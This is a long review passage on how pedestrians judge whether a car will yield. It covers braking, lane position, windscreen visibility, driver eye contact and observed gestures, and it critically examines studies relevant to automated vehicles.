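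### Pitch and sideways movement

When a car brakes, its front end dips, which engineers call pitch. Tian and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 as evidence that people understand sooner what an approaching car is doing when it brakes early and lightly and pitches strongly. But in an ordinary car, lighter braking produces less pitch. An automated car could produce the pitch deliberately, an idea that Bindschädel, Krems and Kiesel explored in 2022.

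A car's position in its lane may also help pedestrians judge whether it will yield. *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, 2024) reviews several studies of this. In a focus group, drivers described moving towards the middle of the road to stop pedestrians from crossing. In a survey by Fuest and others, 58% of drivers reported doing the same to show that they would not yield. Fuest's team also ran a hidden-driver study, in which pedestrians recognised sooner that a car was yielding if it also moved sideways. In a video study by Sripada and others, people found a non-yielding car easier to understand when it moved away from them.

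What drivers report in a survey may differ from what they do. Yang and her colleagues at the University of Leeds measured it.

### A driver and a pedestrian in linked simulators

In most crossing experiments the car follows a script, so it cannot respond to the pedestrian. Yang's team connected two simulators so that 32 pairs of people could respond to each other in real time. The driver sat in a Jaguar cabin on a moving platform and drove along a virtual road with a 30 mph limit. The pedestrian stood in another room with the same road projected around them, and could see the car but not the driver. The researchers had told the pedestrians that a person was driving.

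Each trial began with the pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle such as a bus stop. At a beep that only they could hear, they stepped into view, with the car three, four, five, six or seven seconds away. If they felt safe, they then crossed one lane to a central island, either on a zebra crossing or where there were no markings. The researchers asked the driver and the pedestrian to imagine being late for an important meeting, and reminded drivers that pedestrians had priority on the zebra. Each pair completed 40 trials, and the team analysed 1,279 trials in total.

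When the car was three to five seconds away, drivers generally either braked firmly or hardly braked at all. Those who braked firmly mostly averaged around 3.6 m/s² at three seconds and around 2.6 m/s² at five. When the car was six or seven seconds away, most drivers barely slowed before it was settled who would go first. Average deceleration was 0.68 m/s² at zebra crossings and 0.18 m/s² elsewhere.

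Pedestrians responded to these differences. Average deceleration was 1.03 m/s² when the pedestrian went first and 0.09 m/s² when the car did. Cases where the pedestrian went first formed two clusters. In one, the driver braked late and hard, at around 2.9 m/s², and braked hardest about 22 metres away. In the other, the driver braked early and gently, at about 0.2 m/s², and braked hardest about 72 metres away. When braking was late and soft, the car usually went first.

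Yang interprets the second cluster as a response to soft, early braking, but many of these pedestrians may instead have crossed because the gap was long. A car travelling at 30 mph takes more than five seconds to cover 72 metres, and to stop within that distance it must brake at about 1.25 m/s², roughly seven times the deceleration these drivers applied. However, after accounting for gap length in a statistical model, Yang still found that pedestrians were more likely to go first when the driver braked harder or earlier.

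The zebra markings made pedestrians much more likely to go first. When Yang added the driver's braking and lane position to the model, the markings no longer had a significant effect on their own, though they still changed the effect of the gap. The markings seem to have worked largely by making drivers brake.

Drivers also shifted sideways, moving an average of 24 centimetres away from the pedestrian when the car went first and 15 centimetres away when the pedestrian did. Lee and Domeyer describe drivers as moving towards pedestrians when yielding, but based on these averages, they seem mostly to have moved away less. The 9-centimetre difference would be hard to see from 30 metres away. Lane position predicted who went first, but only weakly, so it may contain more information about the driver's intention than pedestrians use.

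The analysis covered only what the driver did before the pedestrian set off, so the braking came before the crossing. The driver could still have been reacting to the pedestrian, who had already stepped into view, and Yang accepts that each may have influenced the other. Pedestrians also grew bolder over the four repetitions of each situation, especially with gaps of three and four seconds. They may have learned that this particular driver would not hit them, which pedestrians have no chance to learn about a driver they are meeting for the first time.

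Even so, the pairs settled who would go first in more than a thousand encounters without the pedestrian ever seeing the driver.

### When motion is a poor guide

A car may be slowing for something beyond the pedestrian. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) placed a red traffic light and a queue of cars 34 metres past a virtual crossing. An automated car approached at 30 mph and began to brake 40 metres away. In 80% of trials it yielded, braking at 2.43 m/s² and stopping 3 metres short of the pedestrian. In the rest it slowed at 1.52 m/s² to join the queue.

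The two approaches look similar for quite a long time. At 20 metres from the pedestrian, the yielding car would be doing about 33 km/h and the car heading for the queue about 39 km/h. But the second car would still be doing 27 km/h when it reached the pedestrian's path.

When the car had no external display, the 29 participants in the analysis always crossed in front of the yielding car. They crossed in front of the queuing car in 57% of trials, mostly setting off as soon as the gap opened. Later crossings, which began when the car was between 39 and 6 metres away, are more informative. They happened in 21% of trials with the yielding car and 11% with the queuing car. Participants could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they might have been responding to the harder braking without working out the reason for it.

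Misreading the car could be dangerous. Participants collided with the queuing car in two of the 174 trials in which it had no display. Lee and colleagues excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 queuing trials across the whole experiment.

Creeping is ambiguous for a different reason. A car rolling forward at 5 km/h, 3 metres from the pedestrian's path, will arrive in just over two seconds. It needs a deceleration of only 0.3 m/s² to stop in that distance, so the driver can delay the decision until the car has almost reached her path. The pedestrian sees the low speed that usually means yielding, but the car is still getting closer.

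Even when a car has stopped completely, a pedestrian can't tell from its motion whether the driver is waiting for her or about to pull away. Time to arrival doesn't help, because the car's speed is zero. If a car standing 3 metres from her path accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it moves less than 20 centimetres in the first half-second but reaches her path after two seconds. In that time she can walk only 2.8 metres, which is less than the width of a lane. If the car had stopped 8 metres away, it would take about 3.3 seconds to reach her path, and she could walk 4.6 metres, enough to clear most lanes.

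## When a driver can be seen through the windscreen

If a car has stopped or is creeping forward, and its motion does not show what it will do next, a pedestrian may look through the windscreen for the driver. Advice to make eye contact assumes she can see the driver, but that depends on the car's distance, the light and reflections on the glass.

### A test with photographs

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, argue that most pedestrians start to cross before they could have seen the driver. The team photographed a Lincoln MKZ saloon from adult eye level at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, in nine lighting conditions that included direct sun, sunset, tree shade, glare and night. At each distance they took pictures with the driver looking at the road, looking at the camera, and absent.

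Two groups of 180 people then viewed the photographs online. Each person saw 12 photographs, two from each distance, all in the same kind of light. The first group had to say whether the car had a driver, and the second whether the driver was looking forwards or at the camera. Both groups could also answer "I can't see". The team dropped three people who responded implausibly fast, which left 2,148 answers about the driver's presence and 2,136 about gaze.

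"I can't see" made up 71% of the answers about the driver's presence and 87% of those about the driver's gaze. For presence, the share rose from around 60% when the car was 10 metres away to 90% at 25 metres. For gaze, it was already 60% at 5 metres and reached 91% at 15. Beyond 5 metres, "I can't see" was the most common answer in every kind of light, so the night photographs alone do not explain the high shares.

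People who gave a definite answer were often wrong. They were right about 80% of the time on whether there was a driver, but only about 60% of the time on where the driver was looking, when guessing would have scored 50%. If everyone who gave a definite answer either could see or was guessing, an accuracy of 60% means that only one in five of these answers came from somebody who could see. On that assumption, people could see whether there was a driver in about 17% of all the photographs in the first task, and where the driver was looking in about 2% of those in the second.

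AlAdawy and colleagues summarise their results by saying that over 90% of people cannot determine the driver's gaze at 15 metres or see the driver at all at 30 metres. These are percentages of answers, not of people. Each person gave two answers at each distance, and might have seen the driver in one photograph but not in the other. In the first task, half the photographs showed an empty seat, and it may be harder to be sure that nobody is there than to recognise a face.

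### How well photographs stand in for a street

Drivers are probably harder to see in photographs on a home computer than on the street. The originals were 3,840 pixels wide, and a screen with half as many pixels across shows only half the detail in each direction unless the viewer zooms in. This detail matters for judging where a driver is looking, because the coloured part of an eye is only about 12 millimetres wide and, at 15 metres, takes up less than a twentieth of a degree of the viewer's field of vision. A camera set for a sunny street can also leave the inside of a car almost black, while a pedestrian's eyes might adjust and pick out a face.

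Still photographs also remove movement. When a real car approaches, reflections slide across the windscreen while the driver stays still behind them. A pedestrian can also notice a head turning towards her, which may be easier than judging from one picture which way it is facing. The participants earned 75 cents or $1.50 for the task and could finish it quickly by pressing "I can't see" each time.

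In other respects the task was easier than crossing a road. Participants had a clear view of the car, knew what to look for, and had no other traffic to watch. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2025), in *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, simulated the view from a pavement for 15 types of vehicle, often with other vehicles in the way. The parts a pedestrian could see most often were the wheels, front wings and headlights, none of which shows the driver.

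In one virtual reality experiment, participants spotted the driver from 34 metres away on average, which is further than nearly anyone managed with the photographs used by AlAdawy and colleagues. The distances reported from those photographs, 15 metres for seeing the driver's gaze and 30 metres for seeing the driver at all, are therefore rough figures for one car shown in one way. The finding that people must be much closer to see the gaze than to see the driver is probably more robust, because an eye is much smaller than a head and shoulders.

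### How much time is left when the driver comes into view

At 25 miles per hour, a car 30 metres away arrives in 2.7 seconds, and one 15 metres away arrives in 1.3. Very few people will step out into gaps this short if the car keeps coming. So someone who crosses before the car must have decided to when it was further away and she probably could not see the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that at this speed more than 99% of pedestrians would have begun crossing before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze.

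This reasoning assumes the car keeps its speed, but the paper is about cars slowing down for a pedestrian. A slowing car spends much longer at close range. The last column of the table is for a car that brakes evenly from 25 miles per hour at 2 m/s² and stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian's path.

| Distance from the pedestrian's path | Time to arrival at a steady 25 mph | Time to arrival at a steady 13 km/h | Time until the braking car stops |
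|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.7 s | 8.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 15 m | 1.3 s | 4.2 s | 3.5 s |
| 10 m | 0.9 s | 2.8 s | 2.6 s |
| 5 m | 0.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |

The braking car is within 15 metres of the pedestrian's path for three and a half seconds before it stops 3 metres away, closer than in any of the photographs. If she has waited this long, she has time to look for the driver and, in daylight, a fair chance of seeing one. Tian and colleagues found that many pedestrians do wait.

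AlAdawy and colleagues are therefore probably right about pedestrians who cross because the gap is long enough. These pedestrians do not need to see the driver and usually could not do so in time. The argument does not hold for pedestrians who do not take the gap and wait for the car to yield, and it is in their decision that the driver's intentions matter.

Slow traffic is another exception. At 13 km/h, roughly the speed of a car looking for a parking space, a car 30 metres away takes about 8 seconds to arrive, and one 15 metres away takes about 4. A pedestrian might then see whether somebody is at the wheel while she still has time to cross, but she could rarely tell where that person was looking.

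AlAdawy and colleagues also infer that an empty car could get through most encounters without pedestrians noticing that it has no driver. This too is more plausible when someone crosses well ahead of the car than when they walk past its bumper.

### Eyesight, reflections and darkness

Even with no glass in the way, people can only tell where someone is looking up to a certain distance. In *A role for eyebrows in regulating the visibility of eye gaze direction*, Watt, Craven and Quinn showed observers photographs of faces, scaled to look as they would from 1 to 32 metres away, and asked whether the eyes had turned left or right. When observers saw the face for a full second, they could detect a turn of about 0.8 degrees at every distance up to about 15 metres, but they did much worse beyond that. When the face appeared for only a fiftieth of a second, the limit fell to about 8 metres.

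Watt and colleagues suggest that people may compare the two patches of white on either side of the iris, and cannot do so once the patches are too small to tell apart. A driver's sunglasses would hide this cue completely. Each experiment had only two participants, one of whom was an author, so the exact distances may not hold for everyone.

The eye movement a pedestrian needs to detect is usually much larger than 0.8 degrees. If she stands 3 metres to the side of the driver's line of travel, the driver has to look about 31 degrees away from straight ahead to see her from 5 metres, 11 degrees from 15 metres and 6 degrees from 30. Anyone with normal sight should easily detect this movement at 5 metres. Yet 60% of the answers about gaze at that distance in the photographs were "I can't see", so the obstacle was probably the windscreen, the light or the photograph itself. At 15 metres the viewer's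 eyesight also becomes a limit.

A windscreen hides the driver partly because it slopes backwards. To someone standing in front of the car, it tends to reflect the sky, while the roof keeps the driver in shade. If the glass reflects a tenth of the light from a sky that is 20 times as bright as the driver's face, the reflection will be twice as bright as the face. Where the glass reflects a dark building or a tree, the pedestrian may see the driver. The driver can therefore disappear and reappear as the car moves along a street.

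Tinted glass should make the driver harder to see, though AlAdawy and colleagues did not vary the tint. Daylight has to pass through the car's glass twice, once to reach the driver's face and once to reach the pedestrian. If tinting halves the light that each pane lets through, the face will look a quarter as bright, while the reflection from the windscreen's outer surface will be as bright as before.

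At night the windscreen reflects less sky, but less light falls on the driver. Fotios, Yang and Cheal (2013), in *Effects of outdoor lighting on judgements of emotion and gaze direction*, tested 30 people with photographs of faces on a screen lit only by a sodium or metal halide lamp. Each face appeared for one second, at the size it would have from 2, 4 or 10 metres away, and participants said whether its eyes were looking at them or away. The researchers chose three brightness levels to cover the range they expected on residential streets in Britain. Participants did better than chance only at the highest level, a luminance of 1 candela per square metre. The type of lamp made little difference.

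Unlike the faces these participants saw, a driver's face at night is under a roof, behind a windscreen and above two bright headlights. A pedestrian on a residential street after dark will therefore seldom be able to tell where a driver is looking, even when the car is close. A street lamp in the right place or a light inside the car might still show her that someone is there.

### Where pedestrians look as a car approaches

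For *Gaze patterns in pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2019), Dey and others tracked the eyes of 26 people while a car with a human driver approached and slowed down to yield. When the car was far away, people looked at their surroundings or at the road in front of the car. As it came nearer, their gaze gradually moved to the windscreen.

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, summarising eye-tracking work by Dey and others, report that people were no longer willing to cross once a vehicle was 40 metres away. At 25 miles per hour, a vehicle covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, which is about the shortest gap many people accept. Judging by the photographs, they could hardly have seen a driver at that distance. They seem to have used the car's motion to decide against crossing ahead of it, and to have looked at the windscreen later, when they could cross only if the car yielded.

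Pedestrians who look at the windscreen of an approaching car may be looking for the driver. According to *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2021), Dey's team found that dark interiors and reflections made eye contact difficult, but pedestrians still looked at the windscreen of a nearby vehicle for information about the driver's intentions. A simpler explanation for some of these looks is that the windscreen fills more of the pedestrian's view as the car gets closer, and is nearer to her eye level than the bumper is.

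In a 2021 study, de Winter and others had people walk around a car park wearing eye trackers. Later papers describe the findings in different but compatible ways. Onkhar and colleagues, whose team included de Winter, say that pedestrians frequently sought eye contact with drivers. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon report that most participants concentrated on parts of a vehicle that its movement affects, such as the front, back and wheels, and that a significant portion also looked at the windscreen. Cars in a car park are slow and close, so pedestrians have a better chance of seeing a driver there than on most streets, and more reason to try.

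In a video experiment by Guo and others, which Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon also summarise, people looked longest at the windscreen and almost as long at the grille. But some of the cars had an external display in one of those two places, so participants may have been reading the display.

### Believed and actual eye contact

AlAdawy and colleagues asked participants two questions before showing them any photographs. Sixty-six percent said they try to make eye contact with the driver at a crosswalk without traffic lights, and 79% said pedestrians are able to see through a windscreen and make eye contact. When the team repeated the second question after the task, the share who said yes fell to 53%. Of the participants, 104 changed their answer from yes to no, so about a dozen must have changed from no to yes.

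AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people are largely mistaken when they think they make eye contact with drivers before crossing. They suggest that pedestrians explain their decisions to themselves afterwards. A pedestrian looks towards the windscreen, the car slows down, and she concludes that the driver saw her looking. She may remember eye contact when she saw only a braking car and the sky reflected in its windscreen.

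This is plausible, but the survey does not establish it. The first question was about what people try to do, and someone can try without succeeding. The second did not mention distance, so participants who said yes may have been thinking of a car standing a few metres away, which would make their answer reasonable. After the task, 53% still believed that eye contact was possible. The fall is hard to interpret, because most participants had just spent the task pressing "I can't see". Some may have learned from this that drivers are hard to see through a windscreen, while others may have given the answer they thought was expected.

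To compare belief with reality, researchers need to know when eye contact happens. Onkhar and colleagues point out that earlier studies assumed eye contact rather than measuring it, and that tracking only the pedestrian's eyes cannot show whether the driver was looking back. They tracked both people's eyes while thirty participants stood or walked in front of a parked Toyota Prius indoors, with an experimenter in the driver's seat. Participants followed instructions either to look at the driver or to avoid doing so. The researchers counted eye contact whenever each person's gaze was within 4 degrees of the other's eyes. By measuring how long this lasted, they correctly separated all the trials with eye contact from those without.

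Conditions for seeing the driver were very good. The car was stationary, participants in the standing trials were 5 metres from its front, and the team had parked it away from sunlight to reduce glare. At that distance, 4 degrees is about 35 centimetres, more than the width of a face. The measure also doesn't establish that the pedestrian can see the driver, which would matter more outdoors. On a bright street, the equipment could record eye contact even if a pedestrian looking straight at the driver's face saw only the sky reflected in the windscreen.

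The driver can probably see the pedestrian well enough, because someone in a shaded car looking out at a bright street has the better view. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish between looking in order to see and looking in order to communicate, and a pedestrian can communicate by looking towards a driver she can't see. More drivers stopped when pedestrians stared at them as they approached, and the stare could have worked whether or not the pedestrians could see a face behind the glass. A pedestrian who often finds that drivers stop when she stares has some reason to believe that she makes eye contact with them, even if she seldom sees their eyes.

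## What a driver's gaze tells a pedestrian

A pedestrian who sees a driver facing her still has to work out what the look means. The driver may have noticed her and decided either to stop or to carry on, or he may be looking at a side road or a shop behind her and not have noticed her. A driver who looks straight ahead is just as hard to interpret, because he may have seen her two seconds earlier and already be slowing down.

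### Being seen and being given way

A driver can't choose to yield to a pedestrian he hasn't noticed. His gaze can show her that he has seen her, but he still has to decide whether to stop.

How much a pedestrian learns from being seen depends on how often drivers overlook pedestrians. In the Minnesota observations, drivers yielded in 40% of encounters. Suppose a fifth of the drivers never noticed the pedestrian and so didn't yield. Then half of those who did notice her yielded, and a pedestrian who knew the driver had seen her could raise her estimate of the chance of yielding from 40% to 50%. If every driver had noticed her, knowing she had been seen would not change her estimate. A driver's look is therefore most useful where drivers often miss pedestrians. This may be the case at night, when pedestrians are also least likely to be able to see the driver looking.

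Eye contact can make a driver less inclined to stop. A driver who sees a pedestrian staring at her phone has to allow for the chance that she will step out without looking, but if she looks straight at him, he knows she has seen the car and can expect her to wait. *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2022) quotes a similar anecdote from the design writer Don Norman, who learned to avoid eye contact with other drivers at roundabouts in Mexico City. Once they realised Norman had seen them, they drove on at speed, "because they knew that you knew that they were there".

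Norman was writing about drivers dealing with other drivers, and he thought most places in the United States would not tolerate such games. In the experiment mentioned earlier, more drivers stopped when pedestrians stared at them as they approached, so the effect can also go the other way. To interpret a driver's look, a pedestrian needs some idea of what local drivers usually do after giving one.

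### Varying when the driver looks

In many earlier experiments, the driver either made eye contact with the pedestrian or was distracted by reading a newspaper or talking on the phone. People may have felt safer with a driver who made eye contact only because the distracted one alarmed them. Onkhar and colleagues instead compared a driver looking at the pedestrian with the same driver looking at the road. They also varied when the look began and ended, which earlier studies had not done.

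Researchers recruited 2,000 people through Appen, a website for small online jobs, and kept 1,835 after removing those who had rushed, failed the attention checks or had technical problems. Each person watched 13 animated videos twice, in random order, from the viewpoint of someone standing beside a road 10 metres wide. A small car, a Smart Fortwo, approached from the left at 13.2 km/h. In 11 of the videos it began to brake about 20 metres away, slowed at 1 m/s² and stopped with its front about 12 metres from the pedestrian. It waited for 5.3 seconds and then drove off. In the other two videos it passed without slowing.

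The driver made eye contact by turning his head towards the pedestrian, which took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and then facing her as the car moved. His look could begin or end when the car came into view, started braking, stopped, pulled away or went out of view. He never looked at her in two of the videos, one in which the car yielded and one in which it didn't. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross.

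As the car approached, people felt less and less safe, whether or not the driver was looking. His gaze began to affect how safe they felt soon after the car started braking. At the moment the car stopped, people were holding the key in 49.7% of trials if he had started looking when the braking began, and in 31.3% if he had not yet looked. The car moved identically in both cases.

| What the driver did | Comparison | Effect on feeling safe to cross |
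|---|---|---|
| Looked throughout | Never looked | Safer from soon after braking began until shortly after the car pulled away |
| Started looking as the car began to brake | Looked throughout | Safer while the car was braking |
| Started looking as the car stopped | Looked throughout | Slightly safer for parts of the wait and of the pulling away |
| Stopped looking as the car stopped | Never looked | Less safe while the car stood still, and until after it had pulled away |
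| Stopped looking as the car pulled away | Looked throughout | Felt unsafe sooner once the car moved |
| Looked throughout, in a car that did not yield | Never looked, in a car that did not yield | Little difference |

People felt less safe with the driver who looked at the pedestrian while braking but looked away as the car stopped than with a driver who never looked. The first driver had plainly seen the pedestrian, so this suggests that people were judging his intentions as well as his awareness. Presumably they thought he had finished waiting and was about to go.

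A driver's look had a stronger effect when it began with the braking than when it lasted throughout the approach. A driver who turns his head just as the car slows may help the pedestrian see that he is slowing for her and not for a queue further on. Pedestrians may also simply notice a turning head more easily than a steady look.

The car's motion still had the larger effect. When the car pulled away, people started to release the key within 200 to 300 milliseconds, whatever the driver was doing. They released it somewhat later if he kept looking at the pedestrian. A driver's look can therefore reassure a pedestrian for slightly too long, which would matter if she had just stepped off the kerb.

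Onkhar and colleagues also scored how well the keypresses matched what the car was doing. The score was the average of two percentages: how often people held the key while the car was braking or standing, and how often they didn't while it was pulling away. The two highest scores came from videos in which the driver started looking as he braked and kept looking at least until he pulled away. But scores were similar across the 11 videos with a yielding car, with an average of 62.6% and a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. So although the driver's gaze made people feel much safer at particular moments, it only slightly improved their judgement of when it was safe to cross.

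Participants also had trouble seeing the driver's gaze from far away. When he looked at them only until the car began to brake, 38% reported eye contact, compared with 16% who mistakenly reported it when the car yielded but he looked straight ahead throughout. His gaze first affected their keypresses when the car was about 25 metres away.

### How far the keypresses can be trusted

Participants knew the study was about eye contact, because the job was titled "Eye contact in traffic" and the instructions mentioned that some drivers would make eye contact. After every video, participants had to say whether the driver had done so and how much it had helped them decide. Even people who normally watch only the car therefore had good reason to watch the driver. The difference of 18 percentage points is probably larger than it would be among people who hadn't been prompted to do so.

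Participants may also have learned from the videos that a look meant the car would stop. In six of the 13 videos, the driver turned towards the pedestrian partway through, and the car yielded in all six. An attentive participant could have noticed this pattern after a few trials, but drivers on a street are unlikely to be so consistent.

The animation made the driver easier to see than he might be in life. The picture covered only 21 degrees of the scene, so on a laptop screen 34 centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres away, a car 12 metres away would look about as large as a real car 8 metres away. In the photographs that AlAdawy and colleagues used, most people could not see where the driver was looking even from 5 metres. Onkhar and colleagues accept that the effect might also be smaller or briefer with faster cars.

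About 60% of the participants lived in Venezuela. Their ratings of how intuitive the driver's eye contact was in each video correlated almost perfectly with those from the United States (0.999), and nearly as strongly with those from Russia, India and Egypt. But the share of time that participants held the key differed by country, from 33% in the United States and Egypt to 47% in Russia. The large Venezuelan share is therefore less of a problem for comparisons between videos than for the percentages themselves.

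The keypress is a bigger concern. When the car stopped with the driver looking at them, people were holding the key in only half of the trials, although a stationary car 12 metres away leaves plenty of room to cross. In the virtual reality experiment with the queue of cars, every participant crossed in front of a yielding car that had no external display. Some of the online participants may have pressed the key a moment later, and some were not concentrating. People who reported the worst concentration held the key for an average of 20% of the time, compared with 37% for those who reported the best. Even careful participants were using the key to report how safe they felt rather than when they would cross.

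Onkhar and colleagues conclude that eye contact is not dispensable and that automated cars may need something to replace it. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a driver's gaze affects how safe people feel in front of a braking or stopped car when they can see the driver and are paying attention to him. It doesn't show that they couldn't cross safely without eye contact.

### Still pictures of drivers

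In 2017, Yang (not the Yang who linked the two simulators in Leeds) showed 40 people pictures of a driver who, according to Onkhar and colleagues, was making eye contact, talking on the phone, asleep or hidden behind blacked-out windows. People felt more certain that they could cross safely when the driver made eye contact. This is unsurprising because the alternatives included a sleeping driver, and a driver who simply watched the road might have reassured them almost as much.

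*Blinded windows and empty driver seats* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and colleagues, 2022) describes two online experiments on cyclists. Participants saw still images of a car about to cross their cycle path and chose whether to brake or keep pedalling. They had first watched short videos to get an idea of the speeds, about 17 km/h for the bicycle and 14 km/h for the car.

The first experiment, with 1,260 people, found no consistent effect of eye contact, but it was poorly suited to finding one. Only the driver of the ordinary car looked at the cyclist, and only in the images where the car was furthest away, 1.5 seconds from the point of conflict. People were also less likely to brake when the car was further away, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the look from that of the extra time.

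They corrected this in the second experiment, with 1,086 people, by editing four images of the ordinary car to make versions of each with and without eye contact. In three of the four, eye contact raised the share of people who would keep pedalling by 8 to 11 percentage points. It had no such effect in the fourth, where the driver was hard to see. Even in that image, 79% of people reported that a driver was visible, so many of them probably saw someone there but couldn't tell where he was looking.

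This result is useful because participants were not told that the study was about eye contact. After each image, they answered questions about the car's windows, stickers and "GO" sign and whether they could see a driver, but none about his gaze. The questions may still have drawn their attention to the windscreen. Participants also took more than five seconds to respond, compared with just over one second in the first experiment. On a real cycle path, the car would have reached the point of conflict long before they decided. Cyclists may use a driver's gaze if they have five seconds to study him, but they may not have time to look at it if they must decide within a second.

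### Whose attention pedestrians want

If pedestrians only want to know that somebody has seen them, it shouldn't matter whether that person is driving. Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues (2022), in *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, asked 462 French-speaking pedestrians to imagine standing at a crosswalk without traffic lights as a car approached. The person behind the wheel was either driving an ordinary car, driving an automated car by hand, watching the road while the car drove itself, or neither driving nor watching. Participants rated, from "never" to "always", how often they would seek eye contact to show they wanted to cross, and how often they would make sure the driver had made eye contact before they decided whether to cross.

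Participants wanted eye contact most often with someone who was driving, less often with someone who was only watching the road, and least often with someone who was doing neither. A person watching the road can see a pedestrian just as well as one who is driving, so participants seem to have cared whether that person would decide what the car did next. This fits the reaction to the driver who looked away in the animated videos. In both cases, people seem to want the driver to look at them because it may help them predict what the car will do.

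The lowest ratings are less informative, since nobody can make eye contact with a person who isn't looking. The questionnaire also described who was in control, which a pedestrian on a street usually cannot see. Participants said that before deciding to cross, they would check for eye contact slightly more often with the driver of an automated car being driven by hand than with the driver of an ordinary car. Sahaï and colleagues suggest that participants doubted who was really in control of the automated car.

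The team gave similar questionnaires to 279 cyclists and 202 kick scooter riders. Both groups were generally less interested in eye contact with someone who wasn't watching the road, though scooter riders under 20 showed no such difference when deciding whether to cross. All of these answers are about imagined encounters, and people may look for the driver more or less often in real traffic than they expect.

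### Tracking both people's eyes

A pedestrian can learn something from a driver's look only if she is looking too. In *Algorithmic detection of eye contact in driver-pedestrian interactions*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Onkhar tracked the eyes of 31 participants and a driver in a parked Toyota Prius. When participants were standing at the kerb, they and the driver looked at each other for a median of 0.42 seconds on one side of the car and 0.54 seconds on the other. When participants were walking across, they and the driver looked at each other for 1.23 or 1.39 seconds, depending on the side the participants started from.

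These participants had been told to make eye contact with the driver of a stationary car, so the times may differ in traffic. They are still much shorter than the looks in the animated videos, which lasted at least 3.6 seconds. A driver may keep looking after the pedestrian glances away, but the pedestrian would then have to notice his gaze out of the corner of her eye. Onkhar found moments when the driver was looking at a participant who was probably looking at the car's number plate or a wing mirror.

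The method was too coarse to confirm this. It could detect eye contact only to within 15 to 30 degrees, which at 5 metres is an error of 1.3 to 2.9 metres. The later Delft study of a parked Prius did better at classifying whole trials, but it is still hard to tell what each person was looking at at any moment.

In *Stopping by looking*, Mok, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2022) made a car's yielding depend on where its occupant looked. Seventeen pairs of people wore virtual reality headsets with eye trackers. One person in each pair was a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, and the other was the occupant of an approaching automated car. The car yielded if the occupant looked at the pedestrian in one set of trials, and if the occupant looked away in another. A coloured beam of light showed the pedestrian where the occupant was looking, and the pedestrian held down a button whenever she felt safe to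 cross.

Having a car stop when its occupant looks away is a precaution, since nobody is then watching the pedestrian. If the occupant is watching, somebody is aware of the hazard and the car can carry on. A human driver may reason similarly when he sees someone waiting at the kerb, keeps an eye on her and drives past.

Pedestrians' button presses matched the car's behaviour better under either rule than in baseline trials, where the car yielded or not regardless of the occupant's gaze. This comparison favours both rules, because the baseline trials always came first and had no beam of light. Still, it shows that people can use either rule when they know which one applies and can see where the occupant is looking. Drivers and pedestrians both preferred the car that stopped when the occupant looked at the pedestrian. On an ordinary street, nobody has told the pedestrian which rule the driver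 is following, and the driver may not be following any rule.

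## What drivers and pedestrians exchange on real streets

A driver could wave a pedestrian across or flash the headlights so that she doesn't have to guess whether the car will yield. Some researchers who have watched crossings report that such signals are very rare, while others report that drivers and pedestrians communicate most of the time. They disagree largely because they counted different things in different places.

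### Counting signals in Leeds, Athens and Munich

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues watched people cross at six places without traffic lights, one in Leeds, one in Athens and four in Munich. Nearly all the roads had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and drivers had priority everywhere except at a zebra crossing in Munich. Observers worked in pairs, one watching a pedestrian and the other the driver of an approaching vehicle, and recorded what happened in an app that listed 99 kinds of event. The team later merged these into 20 categories, which covered how each party moved, whether pedestrians looked at the traffic, and whether anyone used a hand gesture, the horn or the headlights.

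Of 989 observations, 701 were interactions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. No driver used the horn, and two flashed their lights. Pedestrians made a hand gesture in about 6% of interactions, and drivers gestured in 4% of the 475 interactions with data on drivers' hands. 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

Drivers and pedestrians changed their movement far more often than they gestured. About three-quarters of the pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing. At the zebra crossing, 73% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. Across the other five sites, about 20% of drivers slowed and 10% stopped.

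These rates may make gestures seem less useful than they are. A driver who isn't going to yield has little reason to wave a pedestrian across, and most of these drivers did not slow for the pedestrian. If all the gestures came from drivers who slowed, about one in seven of those drivers gestured. The team also avoided rush hours, because it was too hard to follow two individuals in heavy traffic. They may have missed some of the jams in which people most need to negotiate.

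The observers had also planned to record eye contact, but they dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" after a trial run because they could not be certain when it happened. The low rates are therefore for gestures, lights and horns, and the study doesn't show how often drivers and pedestrians looked at each other.

### What the pedestrians said they had used

At three of the sites, a third researcher stopped pedestrians who had just crossed and asked what had helped them decide it was safe. Sixty-seven people answered in Leeds, 63 in Athens and 14 in Munich. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using significantly more of the listed information about the vehicle, such as its speed, distance and braking, than about the driver, such as eye contact, a nod or a gesture. About half said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich only about 20% said so, but with 14 respondents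 that is about three people.

Lee and colleagues conclude that pedestrians rely mainly on how the vehicle moves. However, half the people in Leeds and Athens seem to have used some cue from the driver. Across the three cities, 27% reported that the driver had returned their eye contact, though some of them may have been mistaken.

The scoring also limits the comparison because it counts the options people chose without measuring how much each one influenced them. Each person's score was the share of options they chose, out of seven for the vehicle and five for the driver. Somebody who noticed the car's speed, distance and braking but crossed only because the driver nodded would score 43% for the vehicle and 20% for the driver.

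### Why other researchers report more communication

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, agree with Lee and colleagues. They describe explicit communication as "rare to non-existent" and conclude that eye contact plays no major role and that how vehicles move matters more.

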